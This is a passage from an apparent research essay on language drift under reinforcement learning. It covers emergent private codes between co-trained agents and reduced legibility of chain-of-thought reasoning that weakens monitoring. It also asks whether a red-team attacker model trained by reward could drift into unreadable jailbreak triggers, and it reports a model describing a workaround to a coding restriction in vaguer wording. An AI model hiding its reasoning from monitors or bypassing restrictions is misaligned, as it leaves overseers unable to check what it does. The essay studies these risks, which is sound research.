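The speaker was trained in several ways. One speaker started untrained and learned only from the reward. Others were first trained to caption images using human descriptions, and then learned from the reward with a KL penalty, without one, or while continuing to train on captioning. The remaining speakers used reranking, in which a frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions and the reward trained only a small component that picked one. With reranking, the reward could affect which caption the speaker chose without changing how the captioning model wrote.

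One reranker picks by a freely learned score. The other has its own model of the listener and prefers captions with a high value of

*p*(target | caption, both pictures) · *p*(caption | target).

The left factor is the reranker's estimate of the probability that a listener would choose the correct picture after hearing the caption. The right factor is the caption's probability under the frozen captioning model.

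The results below are for pairs of similar pictures. Each speaker trained on reward had a listener that learned alongside it. Random guessing would succeed half the time, and log probabilities closer to zero mean more ordinary text.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People | log *p*(*m*) | log *p*(*m* given *i*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from nothing | 0.98 | 0.50 | – | – |
| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | −7.72 |
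| Captioning, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | −279.55 |
| Same, with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | −10.78 |
| Reward with light captioning practice | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 | −19.67 |
| Reward with heavier captioning practice | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 | −10.64 |
| Reranking by learned score | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 | −8.79 |
| Reranking by predicted listener | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 | −8.59 |

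The speaker trained from scratch communicated most successfully with its own listener, but people could only guess what its messages meant. Reward training without a penalty ruined the captioning model's English, producing messages such as "it is camping camping", with many more repeats. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of this damage by the structural measure, but people still scored lower with the penalised speaker (69%) than with the captioning model that had no reward training (78%).

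Reranking was the only approach that made messages more useful to people than plain captions, but it did not fully prevent drift. When the reranker used a freely learned score, the trained listener scored 11 points higher than people, and this was the speaker that used "tree" to mean the ground. A speaker and listener can still develop a private convention when the language model is frozen, because the convention can depend on which sentence the speaker picks.

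Lazaridou and colleagues isolated this effect by having the reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. They varied only how much of the two networks could learn from the reward.

| What learned from the reward on the speaker's side or both | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
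| The choice, and the speaker's image processing | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The choice, and both agents' image processing | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more parts adapted, the trained pair did better and people did worse. This setting produced "Mike has a hat". A choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and picking out one of two pictures takes only one bit, so the pair could use a code without any odd words. The effect was modest, since people still chose correctly 88% of the time, but no penalty on unnatural text could have removed it.

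#### A listener that does not learn

In another experiment, the listener was trained on human captions and then frozen while the speakers trained against it. People's success rose for the speaker with the KL penalty (0.69 to 0.75) and for reranking by learned score (0.81 to 0.86). It barely changed for the other reranker (0.86 to 0.87) and fell slightly for the speaker with light captioning practice (0.71 to 0.68).

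Although a frozen listener cannot learn a new convention, some speakers did better with it than with people. The freely learned reranker scored 0.93 with the frozen listener and 0.86 with people, and the speaker with light captioning practice scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people. The listener was not better than people at understanding captions in general, since it scored 0.82 to their 0.87 when a simple rule selected distinctive captions from those that people had written. Most likely, the speakers had found wordings to which this particular listener was unusually sensitive. That would be a mild form of trigger, and it resembles what happened to the negotiators with a frozen partner.

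### Training on several tasks

Words keep their meanings partly because people use them for many purposes. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) asked whether varied use would also keep meanings stable between neural networks. In their setup, an instructor network takes the situation as input and sends an order in English, and an executor network carries it out.

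They first analysed a signalling game with two orders, "push red" and "push blue". Let θ_E be the probability that the executor takes an order at its ordinary meaning, and θ_I the probability that the instructor uses the orders that way. Reward training changes the two numbers at rates proportional to

θ_E − ½ for the instructor, and θ_I − ½ for the executor.

The instructor and executor each adapt to the other's current habits. Jacob and colleagues proved that the meanings end up swapped if θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, where θ_I is how often the instructor uses orders correctly and θ_E is how often the executor understands them correctly. For example, if θ_I starts at 0.3 and θ_E at 0.6, the instructor at first improves at a rate of 0.1, but the executor gets worse at a rate of 0.2. The executor soon falls below 0.5, and the instructor then starts getting worse too. Eventually "push red" reliably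 means blue, and the pair earns full reward.

Training can also include a second task, in which the correct buttons are reversed and a different instructor directs the same executor. If both instructors start with the same habits, their effects on the executor cancel out, because what helps in one task hurts in the other. Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to the executor, which still favours the ordinary meanings. As the instructors start to use the orders properly, both push the executor further towards those meanings. Jacob and colleagues proved that the meanings then never swap, provided that the executor starts out right more than half the time. The proof covers agents with one adjustable number each, so it explains a mechanism but guarantees nothing about large networks.

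They tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The instructor network chose from a fixed list of 500 orders written by people, so only the meaning of the orders could drift. The instructor and executor networks first learned to imitate human players and then trained to win. Some executors trained under one set of rules with one instructor, and others trained under three sets of rules with a separate instructor for each set.

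Jacob and colleagues tested whether the executors still understood ordinary orders by pairing them with an instructor trained only to imitate people. The single-task executor won 48.4% of its games and the multitask executor won 60.7%. Some of this gap probably came from practice, since the multitask executor had played about three times as many games in total. A single-task executor with three times the usual training won 59.2%. With instructors from three other rule variants, the multitask executor led the longer-trained single-task executor by between 2 and 4 points.

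Jacob and colleagues got clearer evidence by testing word meanings directly. They ordered each executor to build a particular unit and recorded what it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over all unit types, came to 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. The multitask executor had drifted a third less, but still a good deal.

The word most prone to drift was "swordman". Spearmen were slightly stronger under the game's rules, so an executor that built a spearman when told to build a swordman tended to win more often. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this advantage pushed the word's meaning to shift. The executor benefited from misunderstanding the order, whatever the instructor had intended, so the shift did not need to begin as a useful code.

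### Common reward, learning receivers and small networks

In nearly all of these games, the sender and receiver shared a reward. As in Skyrms's urn model, any success with an odd message reinforced that message in every player that was learning. "Punk" could become a word for a child because both translators gained from it. The negotiators were a partial exception because they competed over the hats and books, but each could gain from a trade and both lost if they failed to agree.

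The receiver usually learned as well, but some experiments froze it. Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiating models close to English by freezing one of them and, as a second safeguard, adding regular training on human dialogues. Freezing the listener also helped in most of the comparisons by Lazaridou and colleagues. In both cases, the sender could still exploit the frozen receiver's peculiarities.

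The networks were also tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues used translators with a single recurrent layer of 256 units, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The captioning model of Lazaridou and colleagues had a vocabulary of 2,685 words and learned from descriptions of about 8,000 synthetic scenes. Such networks learn English only weakly, and a few thousand updates can easily erase it. A larger model starts out much better at ordinary language but also has more capacity to learn a code, so its size could make drift either less or more likely.

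Later work on larger models has not settled the question. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) reports that when modern language models were trained by playing Lewis and colleagues' negotiation game with each other, their dialogues became less diverse, which is closer to mode collapse than to a new language. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still lists language drift among the risks of training a language model for reward. Sullivan and Koller found drift in present-day models training alone, so it does not require a partner.

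## Drift in the reasoning of a single model trained by reward

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often train this text only indirectly, by checking the final answer and ignoring the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple version of this method. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. The wording of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

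An attacker's prompt is in much the same position. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y* the correct answer, the model's chance of a reward is

π(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. Any text that makes the correct answer more likely helps, whether or not a person can follow it, just as any prompt that draws the desired reply earns the attacker its reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the reasoning to the activations inside a network, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

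The model reads its own reasoning as it writes. It generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before, so the text works as a kind of memory. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer but do not faithfully explain the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as logical steps. The writer and reader also share the same weights and reward. In the cooperative games, the sender and receiver were separate agents that had to learn each other's habits, so a single model might develop a private usage more easily.

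### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller, writing in October 2026, compare two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts, which here include written-out reasoning. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[KL(P_HL(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))].

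P_HL is the probability of each combination of reasoning and answer in human language, and E averages over prompts. Nobody can compute P_HL, so it serves only as a fixed point of comparison. This divergence has human language as its first argument, where the usual KL penalty has the trained model. Drift is therefore high when the model rarely writes things that people write, and infinite if it never writes something that people sometimes do.

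In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. They take a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like reasoning available, followed by the best answer, and blend it with the starting model, which keeps a share of 1/(*n* + 1). For every *n*, the blend earns at least as much reward as the starting model, but its drift grows without limit as *n* rises. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, the drift would be about log(*n* + 1), or 6.9 nats when the starting model's share is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million.

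According to the second theorem, there is a finite limit to how far a model can end up from human language after supervised fine-tuning. This is because training never leaves the model a worse match for its example texts than it was at the start, and those texts lie at a fixed distance from human language. The limit could still be high, because it includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the examples. That ratio could be enormous for texts that people write but the examples hardly ever include.

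The third theorem shows that whatever limit developers set on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward. A model that always gives the best answer has infinite drift, because people sometimes give other answers. Blending a little of this model into the highest-reward model within a given limit raises the reward. The blend must therefore lie outside the limit, since no model within it can earn a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance on the hardest tasks.

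### What the definition counts as drift

A lot of readable text counts as drift under this definition. A model that answers every prompt with the same clear sentence has infinite drift, because it never writes any of the other things people write. An attacker that had collapsed onto one polite request would also have infinite drift, although anybody could read its prompts. The usual KL penalty is finite in both cases, and was about 30 nats in the earlier example of a ten-token question.

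The perfect model in the third theorem has infinite drift only because it never gives a wrong answer. Suppose people solve a problem 60% of the time, and a model copies their correct solutions word for word and in the same proportions. If the model still makes a mistake on 1% of its attempts, its drift is about 1.2 nats. The drift is 3.0 nats with one mistake in ten thousand attempts, and 4.9 with one in a million. It keeps rising as mistakes become rarer, even though people wrote all of the model's correct solutions.

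Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as drift. Typical human reasoning is wrong on a task that people usually fail, so they say a model that wrote such reasoning and then answered correctly would have to be interpreting the words in some new way. This is true of that model, but another model could write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. Very improbable text can still be readable, as when a proof takes a mathematician ten years to find but other mathematicians can read it.

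The definition can also miss unreadable text. A model that writes exactly as people do nine times in ten and produces gibberish the rest of the time has a drift of −log 0.9, or about 0.1 nats. This is less than a tenth of the score of the model that copied correct solutions and made 1% mistakes.

The theorems therefore do not by themselves predict unreadable reasoning. The first also establishes only what is possible, and it counts any sequence of models as a training run if the average reward never falls, even a single jump from the starting model to the blend in the proof. A real training run makes small updates based on samples from the current model, and the theorem includes neither the updates nor the samples. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR allows drift but does not in itself cause it, and that for some tasks very little drift may be enough to reach an acceptable reward.

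Experiments on a different remedy also weaken the case for applying the third theorem in practice. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers alone was not enough to make a model depend on its written reasoning, or to make the steps explicit enough for an outside checker to reach the same answer. Adding both qualities to the reward improved them without reducing accuracy. The theorem is about the highest reward any model could reach, and models in training may be far enough below it that they can reason more clearly without lowering their reward.

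### The pull of the starting model

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than it could. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and robot-control models. Of the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning favoured those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end arbitrarily far from it. The divergence also predicted how much a model lost of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96 according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

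One reason is that the model learns from its own samples, so training mostly strengthens things it already writes. Among all models that always answer a question correctly, the one closest to the starting model π_0 keeps π_0's successful outputs in their original proportions and drops the failures. Its divergence from the start is

KL = −log π_0(correct).

Suppose a model solves a problem in ordinary language on 20% of its attempts and in garbled text on 0.1%. This ideal kind of training would move it 1.6 nats, and ordinary solutions would still outnumber garbled ones by 200 to 1. If the model had succeeded only once in ten thousand attempts, training would have to move it at least 9.2 nats. The model would then learn nearly all of its new behavior from those few successes, including any odd wording they happened to contain.

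Sullivan and Koller propose a similar link between difficulty and drift. If the base model can sometimes do a task already, RLVR only has to make the right behaviour more frequent, which they call behaviour sharpening, so the model's language should barely change. On a novel task, the model has to discover new behaviour, and because the reward doesn't constrain the wording of the reasoning, they expect new ways of using language to appear as a side effect. This hypothesis is separate from the theorems, and they could test it.

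### An experiment with arithmetic problems

Sullivan and Koller used three small base models, which had learned to continue text but had no further training as assistants: a Llama model and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The task was GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems with written solutions. These problems are easy for current large models but were hard for two of the three small ones, so they could stand in for a novel task. Each model was trained with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in all.

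A base model often answers a question and then makes up another question to answer. The reward depended only on the last answer, so a model could gain a lot by learning to stop after the first. To estimate how much the models could already do, Sullivan and Koller also counted cases where the first answer was right.

They measured legibility as described earlier, by having outside models read fragments of the reasoning, without the question, and guess the final answer. They then plotted these readers' success against the share of the reasoning they had seen. The legibility figures below are areas between the curve for the RLVR models and the curve for the supervised ones. Negative values mean the RLVR models' reasoning was harder to read.

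| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first and last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to outside models, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling models, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
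| Legibility to sibling models, versions of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results with outside readers fit the hypothesis. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop after the first answer. Its reasoning was as legible after RLVR as after supervised training. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and RLVR made their reasoning harder to follow. The gaps remained between versions of similar accuracy, so they are not simply due to the supervised Llama and Gemma models being better at arithmetic. Sullivan and Koller attribute Gemma's smaller gap to its low success rate, since a model that rarely earns a reward receives few useful updates and cannot change much.

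However, the task was familiar to only one of the three models, and Qwen differs from the others in more than arithmetic skill. A stronger test would be to train the same model on an easy task and a hard one.

Sullivan and Koller concluded from the sibling results that separate RLVR runs drift in different directions. In Llama and Gemma models, reasoning was harder for siblings to read after training by reward than after supervised training. If they are right, developers could not rely on a second model, trained in the same way on the same problems, to monitor the first. But the supervised siblings shared a style because they had all imitated the same written solutions, while the reward-trained siblings had no such text to copy. Muddled reasoning would also be harder for every reader, siblings included, even if all the runs had become muddled in the same way.

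The published samples are still readable. In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", then subtracted the discount and correctly gave the cost of grooming as $70. Sullivan and Koller see this as a shift in what the words refer to. In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. The Gemma model wrongly called 50 + 50 "Lily's total friends", then added 20 to get the correct total of 120. These may be small shifts in meaning, or just mistakes that the reward didn't penalize because the final answers were correct.

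Some of the legibility gap may also come from where the models put their calculations. Several of the RLVR samples begin by restating facts from the question and don't reach the calculation that gives the answer until late. A reader who sees only the first half of such a sample will struggle to guess the answer, even if every sentence is clear.

Sullivan and Koller checked that the reasoning affected the answers of the models that wrote it. In nearly all runs, a model became more confident of its final answer as it received more of its own reasoning. When they replaced this with reasoning of similar length from a different problem, the probability of the original answer dropped, by an average of 0.69 in one of the RLVR-trained Llama runs. So the models were using the content of the text, not just the extra time that writing it gave them. Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem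 experimentally, and they say the drift in these small models is much milder than some of what others have found in large ones.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a much larger test of rewarding only a model's answers. During training, its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI also reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

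The training included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. Every 400 steps, the company replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. Because the reference model kept changing, the penalty could slow the drift over 10,400 steps but could not keep the model near its original language.

To train the model's successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. The reward made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller count this loss as support for their third theorem, but it is weak evidence because the theorem would hold even if every word were in the intended language.

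Mixed English and Chinese is also a poor example of an unreadable channel, since a bilingual monitor or a translator can follow it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that models trained by reward on problems in several languages gradually stopped reasoning in the language of the prompt and went back to whichever language had dominated their original training data. Their performance in less common languages fell sharply.

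### Gibberish in larger models

OpenAI's models have produced stranger text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on chains of thought, gives "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of what o3, an earlier reasoning model, learned to write. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage that the evaluation organisation METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, in which "Ear illusions" comes shortly before an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code. They also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who found that the internal reasoning of several leading models contained text people could not read.

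Such text might be a compact private code, or it might be useless. The same commenter favours the explanation that the model drifted without a purpose, because an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat the same word several times in a row. This is plausible because training can reinforce a meaningless word that appears in successful reasoning, just as it can reinforce a stray fragment in an attacker's prompt.

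In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined whether illegible passages help. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, several reasoning models produced illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and their accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed those passages. This suggested that the models could use text that people could not read.

Part of that evidence has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on 100 difficult science questions, using the same code and type of model but a different hosting company. GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 in Jose's paper to 2.3 in the rerun. No sample in the rerun scored above 5, while 29.4% of Jose's had scored above 7.

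The model also answered more questions correctly on the new host, 40.5% compared with 36.6% before, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. The improvement was largest on the questions with the least legible original reasoning, where the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. nostalgebraist concluded that the first host had probably set the model up incorrectly, causing it to produce near-random strings of words. If so, the gibberish came from the way the host ran DeepSeek-R1 rather than from the model's training.

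Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. Jose still thought other results in the paper suggested that models get some use out of illegible text, and noted that such text could help a model, though less than clear reasoning would. The rerun does not rule this out, because it compared illegible reasoning with legible reasoning, not with no reasoning at all. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes difficulty reproducing the illegible text of OpenAI's models in open models, and warns about the limits of using language models to grade legibility.

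Even a clear drop in accuracy after removing a passage would not prove that the passage had meaning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that irrelevant filler text can improve a leading model's answers, because each additional token lets the model do more internal computation. A monitor could not decode this text, because the filler has no content. To show that a strange passage works as a code, researchers would have to replace it with equally long text and find that the benefit disappeared, much as Sullivan and Koller did when they swapped the reasoning of their small models.

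### Shorter reasoning in the newest models

Measurements of legibility in the strongest models are mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that some earlier studies tested whether a person can follow the text, while others tested whether a weak checker can use it to catch bad responses. The paper adds that reasoning can make sense line by line and still leave out a step that only a strong model could fill in.

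In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguished legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They used a language model to score both, and several leading models scored well on both when tested on difficult benchmarks.

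By September 2026, coverage, meaning how much of its reasoning a model writes down, had become the bigger problem in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. For most lengths of reasoning, the second model did worse than it had with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

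Changes in wording played a smaller part. When Astra got around a restriction in a coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary modular code, while its predecessor had written more openly about bypassing it. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment. The company found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. It was also fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, so the wording seems to be roughly what rewarding results produced.

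*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) likewise reports that Astra appears to work out elementary steps internally and write down only the crucial ones. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of tasks that leading models can complete without written reasoning has doubled about once a year. A model that reasons for its own use can therefore become harder to monitor by writing less, without inventing a new language. An attacker cannot do this to the same extent, because its target responds only to what the attacker sends.

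## Whether the argument from drift applies to an attacker and its target

When two translation networks turned "punk" into a word for a child, both of them earned more by it. An attacker and its target have no such common purpose, and often only the attacker is learning. The experiments on cooperating networks therefore don't carry over by themselves. Anyone who expects an attacker to drift into an unreadable channel has to defend four claims:

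1. The attacker's reward ignores whether people can read its prompts.
2. Some strings that people cannot read move the target.
3. Training can bring the attacker to such strings.
4. The result is a regular channel that the attacker can use again, not a scatter of accidents.

### A reward that ignores the prompt

The basic reward scores only the target's reply, so it doesn't depend on how the prompt reads. Some working systems add a term that scores the prompt too. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a second judge that rates each prompt for coherence, faithfulness to the goal and adherence to a prescribed strategy. The judge multiplies these ratings, so a prompt that fails badly on one of them scores close to zero.

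Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise this prompt score and the score for the target's reply separately, then add them. Suppose an attacker tries four prompts for one goal, of which three are fluent and fail, and one is gibberish and works. Every score is either 0 or 1. After normalisation, the gibberish gets +1.73 on the reply score and the others get −0.58 each. On the prompt score, the gibberish gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. With equal weights these cancel, and training moves the attacker neither towards the gibberish nor away from it. Whether the attacker drifts depends on which score the developers weight more heavily.

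Liu and colleagues, who use a single model as both attacker and target, have a less direct check. Their attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request and earns a bonus if a classifier still puts the new version in the same category. An attacker that turned a harmful request into word fragments would probably lose the bonus, because the classifier would no longer recognise the request as harmful.

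The claim is therefore true of the basic reward and only partly true of these two systems. Even where it is true, the reward doesn't favour unreadable text. If a polite question and a string of fragments work equally well, they earn the same basic reward, and the attacker starts out writing polite questions. Training would favour the fragments only if they worked better. They might work better, because developers mostly train targets to refuse harmful requests that people can read, but that is a guess about targets and doesn't follow from the reward.

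Unreadable strings work against some targets. Wichers and colleagues used gradient search to find prompts that raters scored as incoherent and that still drew unsafe replies. It is less clear whether an attacker trained by reinforcement learning would ever write such a prompt.

### Reaching a string by sampling

Such an attacker learns only from prompts that it samples. If a trigger has 20 tokens, each with a log-probability of −10 under the attacker, the whole string has a log-probability of −200, and the chance of drawing it is e^−200, or about 1.4 × 10^−87. In 50,000 samples, the attacker would draw it 7 × 10^−83 times on average, which in practice means never. That sample count is a high estimate for a small project. In the work of Liu and colleagues, the attacker rewrote half of the 26,000 requests in the training set once each, which gives 13,000 samples.

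Whether an attacker can reach a working prompt depends on the total probability of all the prompts that work. An ordinary paragraph of 60 tokens can also have a log-probability of −200, and the attacker will never write exactly that paragraph, but it can write one of the many others that make the same request. A trigger is out of reach if few other strings have the same effect and all of them are about as improbable.

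Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a theorem about this obstacle. In the notation used here, they define the coverage coefficient as

C = max over *x* of π*(*x*) / π_ref(*x*),

where π_ref is the starting model and π* is the best model allowing for a KL penalty. Roughly, C is the number of samples that one would have to draw from the starting model before seeing a high reward by chance. For a simplified class of models, any learning algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least of the order of

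min{C, exp(R_max/β)},

where R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the best attacker always wrote the 20-token trigger, C would be e^200. The other term covers heavy penalties, under which the best attacker would not use so rare a string anyway.

Lower bounds like this one describe the hardest problems of their kind, and an attacker may face an easier one in which near misses earn some reward. Foster and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token needs good coverage only of single tokens, not whole strings. For the trigger, that would replace e^200 with e^10, or about 22,000.

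A path of small rewarded changes works in a similar way. A given odd token turns up in its place about twice in 50,000 samples. If this token alone, in an otherwise ordinary prompt, makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed, training will make it more common, and after 14 doublings it will appear in about three prompts out of four. The attacker can then find the next odd token by chance while already using the first. Finding all 20 in sequence would take about 440,000 samples just to draw each token once, which is a lot for a small project but far fewer than 10^87. If each token helped regardless of the others, training could find them all in parallel and would need far fewer samples.

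The path fails if two odd tokens work only together, or if the first one makes the prompt worse, as a stray fragment in a sentence often would. In the first case, the chance of drawing both tokens is e^−20, or about one in 500 million, so 50,000 samples would almost certainly miss the pair. Less improbable tokens are easier to find together. A string of 40 tokens with a log-probability of −5 each would still have a total log-probability of −200, but a particular pair of them would turn up about twice in 50,000 samples.

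The judge also affects how easily an attacker can drift towards unreadable attacks, because graded scores, unlike pass-or-fail ones, can reward a near miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues grade replies from 0 to 1, although a reply must meet several criteria to earn much credit. They also describe two prompt-injection attackers whose developers had to cope with very rare successes. One is trained with partial credit from several targets, and the other by comparing attempts with each other. These measures help an attacker learn readable attacks, and they would help it just as much to drift towards unreadable ones.

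Shenfeld and colleagues found that models tended to stay close to their starting point during training even without a KL penalty, which would work against drift into unreadable channels. To explain this, they compared methods that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they learned from failures, and found that using the model's own samples kept it close. An attacker trained on its own samples should therefore tend to stay near its original language even if nobody penalises it for leaving.

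The captioning model that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on reward without a penalty did drift. Its messages had a log-probability of −442 and were at most 25 words long, which is at least 17 nats per word. The original captioning model would almost never have sampled such messages, so training must have reached them in steps. However, the published example mostly repeats one word, and repetition is easy to reach this way because each repeat makes the next more likely. A small captioning network also drifts more easily than a current language model.

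Although this speaker drifted far, it did worse with its own listener than most of the other speakers trained on reward. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the search was too hard because the speaker had to choose among 2,685 words at every position. Their experiment shows that training can lead a model to produce very improbable text, but it doesn't show that training can find a particular improbable string that works well.

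Gradient search through the target removes the sampling barrier because it can find tokens that the attacker would hardly ever sample. Imitation also removes the barrier, because the model then learns what to write from outside examples. If developers first trained an attacker to imitate triggers found by gradient search, it could produce those triggers from the start of reward training.

### A target that does not change

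A frozen target responds to the same string in the same way, apart from the randomness in its sampling. A trigger that works on it by more than luck will therefore work again. That is regular enough to count as an unreadable channel, but it isn't a code because the target has learned nothing.

This limits what the channel can carry. An attacker with ten goals would need a suitable trigger for each, and training the attacker cannot create a sensitivity that the target lacks. Developers can also test a suspicious string on the target as often as they like, removing its tokens one at a time to see which matter. They could then compile a dictionary of triggers, which would stay valid for as long as the target stayed frozen.

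### Opposed rewards

A co-trained target can learn new responses, so it could learn a code, but its reward gives it little reason to. In the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, half of the requests that the attacker disguises are harmful and half are harmless. The target is rewarded for refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones, and the attacker is rewarded when the target makes a mistake. If one point is at stake, the rewards are as follows.

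| | Target answers | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Attacker 1, target −1 | Attacker −1, target 1 |
| **Harmless request** | Attacker −1, target 1 | Attacker 1, target −1 |

A further term penalises the target for harmful replies and rewards the attacker by the same amount, so it doesn't change the conflict.

Now suppose that the attacker slips an odd phrase into a share *p* of its harmful requests and a share *q* of its harmless ones, and that the target has nothing else to go on. The target does best to treat the phrase as a sign of whichever category uses it more, and it is then right with probability

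1/2 + |*p* − *q*|/2.

If the phrase appears in 80% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, the target judges 75% of requests correctly. The attacker does best when the phrase is equally common in both, because it then carries no information about the request's purpose. Any regular link between wording and purpose helps the target identify harmful requests, so the attacker's reward tends to remove the link.

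A code for giving the target instructions would work no better. If "umbrella" came to mean soup, a target told never to recommend soup would lose a point each time it responded to the word by recommending soup. Training would teach it to ignore "umbrella" or to treat the word as a sign of an attack.

The same reasoning holds for any game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By ignoring the attacker's signals, the target can guarantee itself at least what it would get without them. The attacker can hold the target to that amount by sending signals that reveal nothing. A code therefore cannot leave either side better off at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

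*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies communication between two parties whose interests partly conflict. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, the receiver acts on the sender's message, and the action affects them both. At equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. Messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

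Lecture slides from Columbia University contain an example that is simple enough to work through. The fact is a number *m*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver responds by choosing a number *y*. The sender would like *y* to equal *m*, and the receiver would like it to equal *m* + *a*, so *a* measures the conflict. Suppose the sender reports only whether *m* is below or above a cut-off *c*. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range plus *a*, which is *c*/2 + *a* or (1 + *c*)/2 + *a*. A sender whose number is exactly *c* must find the two reports equally good, which requires

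*c* = 1/2 + 2*a*.

With *a* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7, and the sender can credibly report "below 0.7" or "above 0.7" but nothing finer. With *a* = 0.01, the sender can distinguish up to seven ranges. Once *a* reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1 and the sender can convey nothing. These conflicts are mild because both sides want *y* to rise with *m*, whereas in the table for the attacker and target, the two sides' preferences are reversed.

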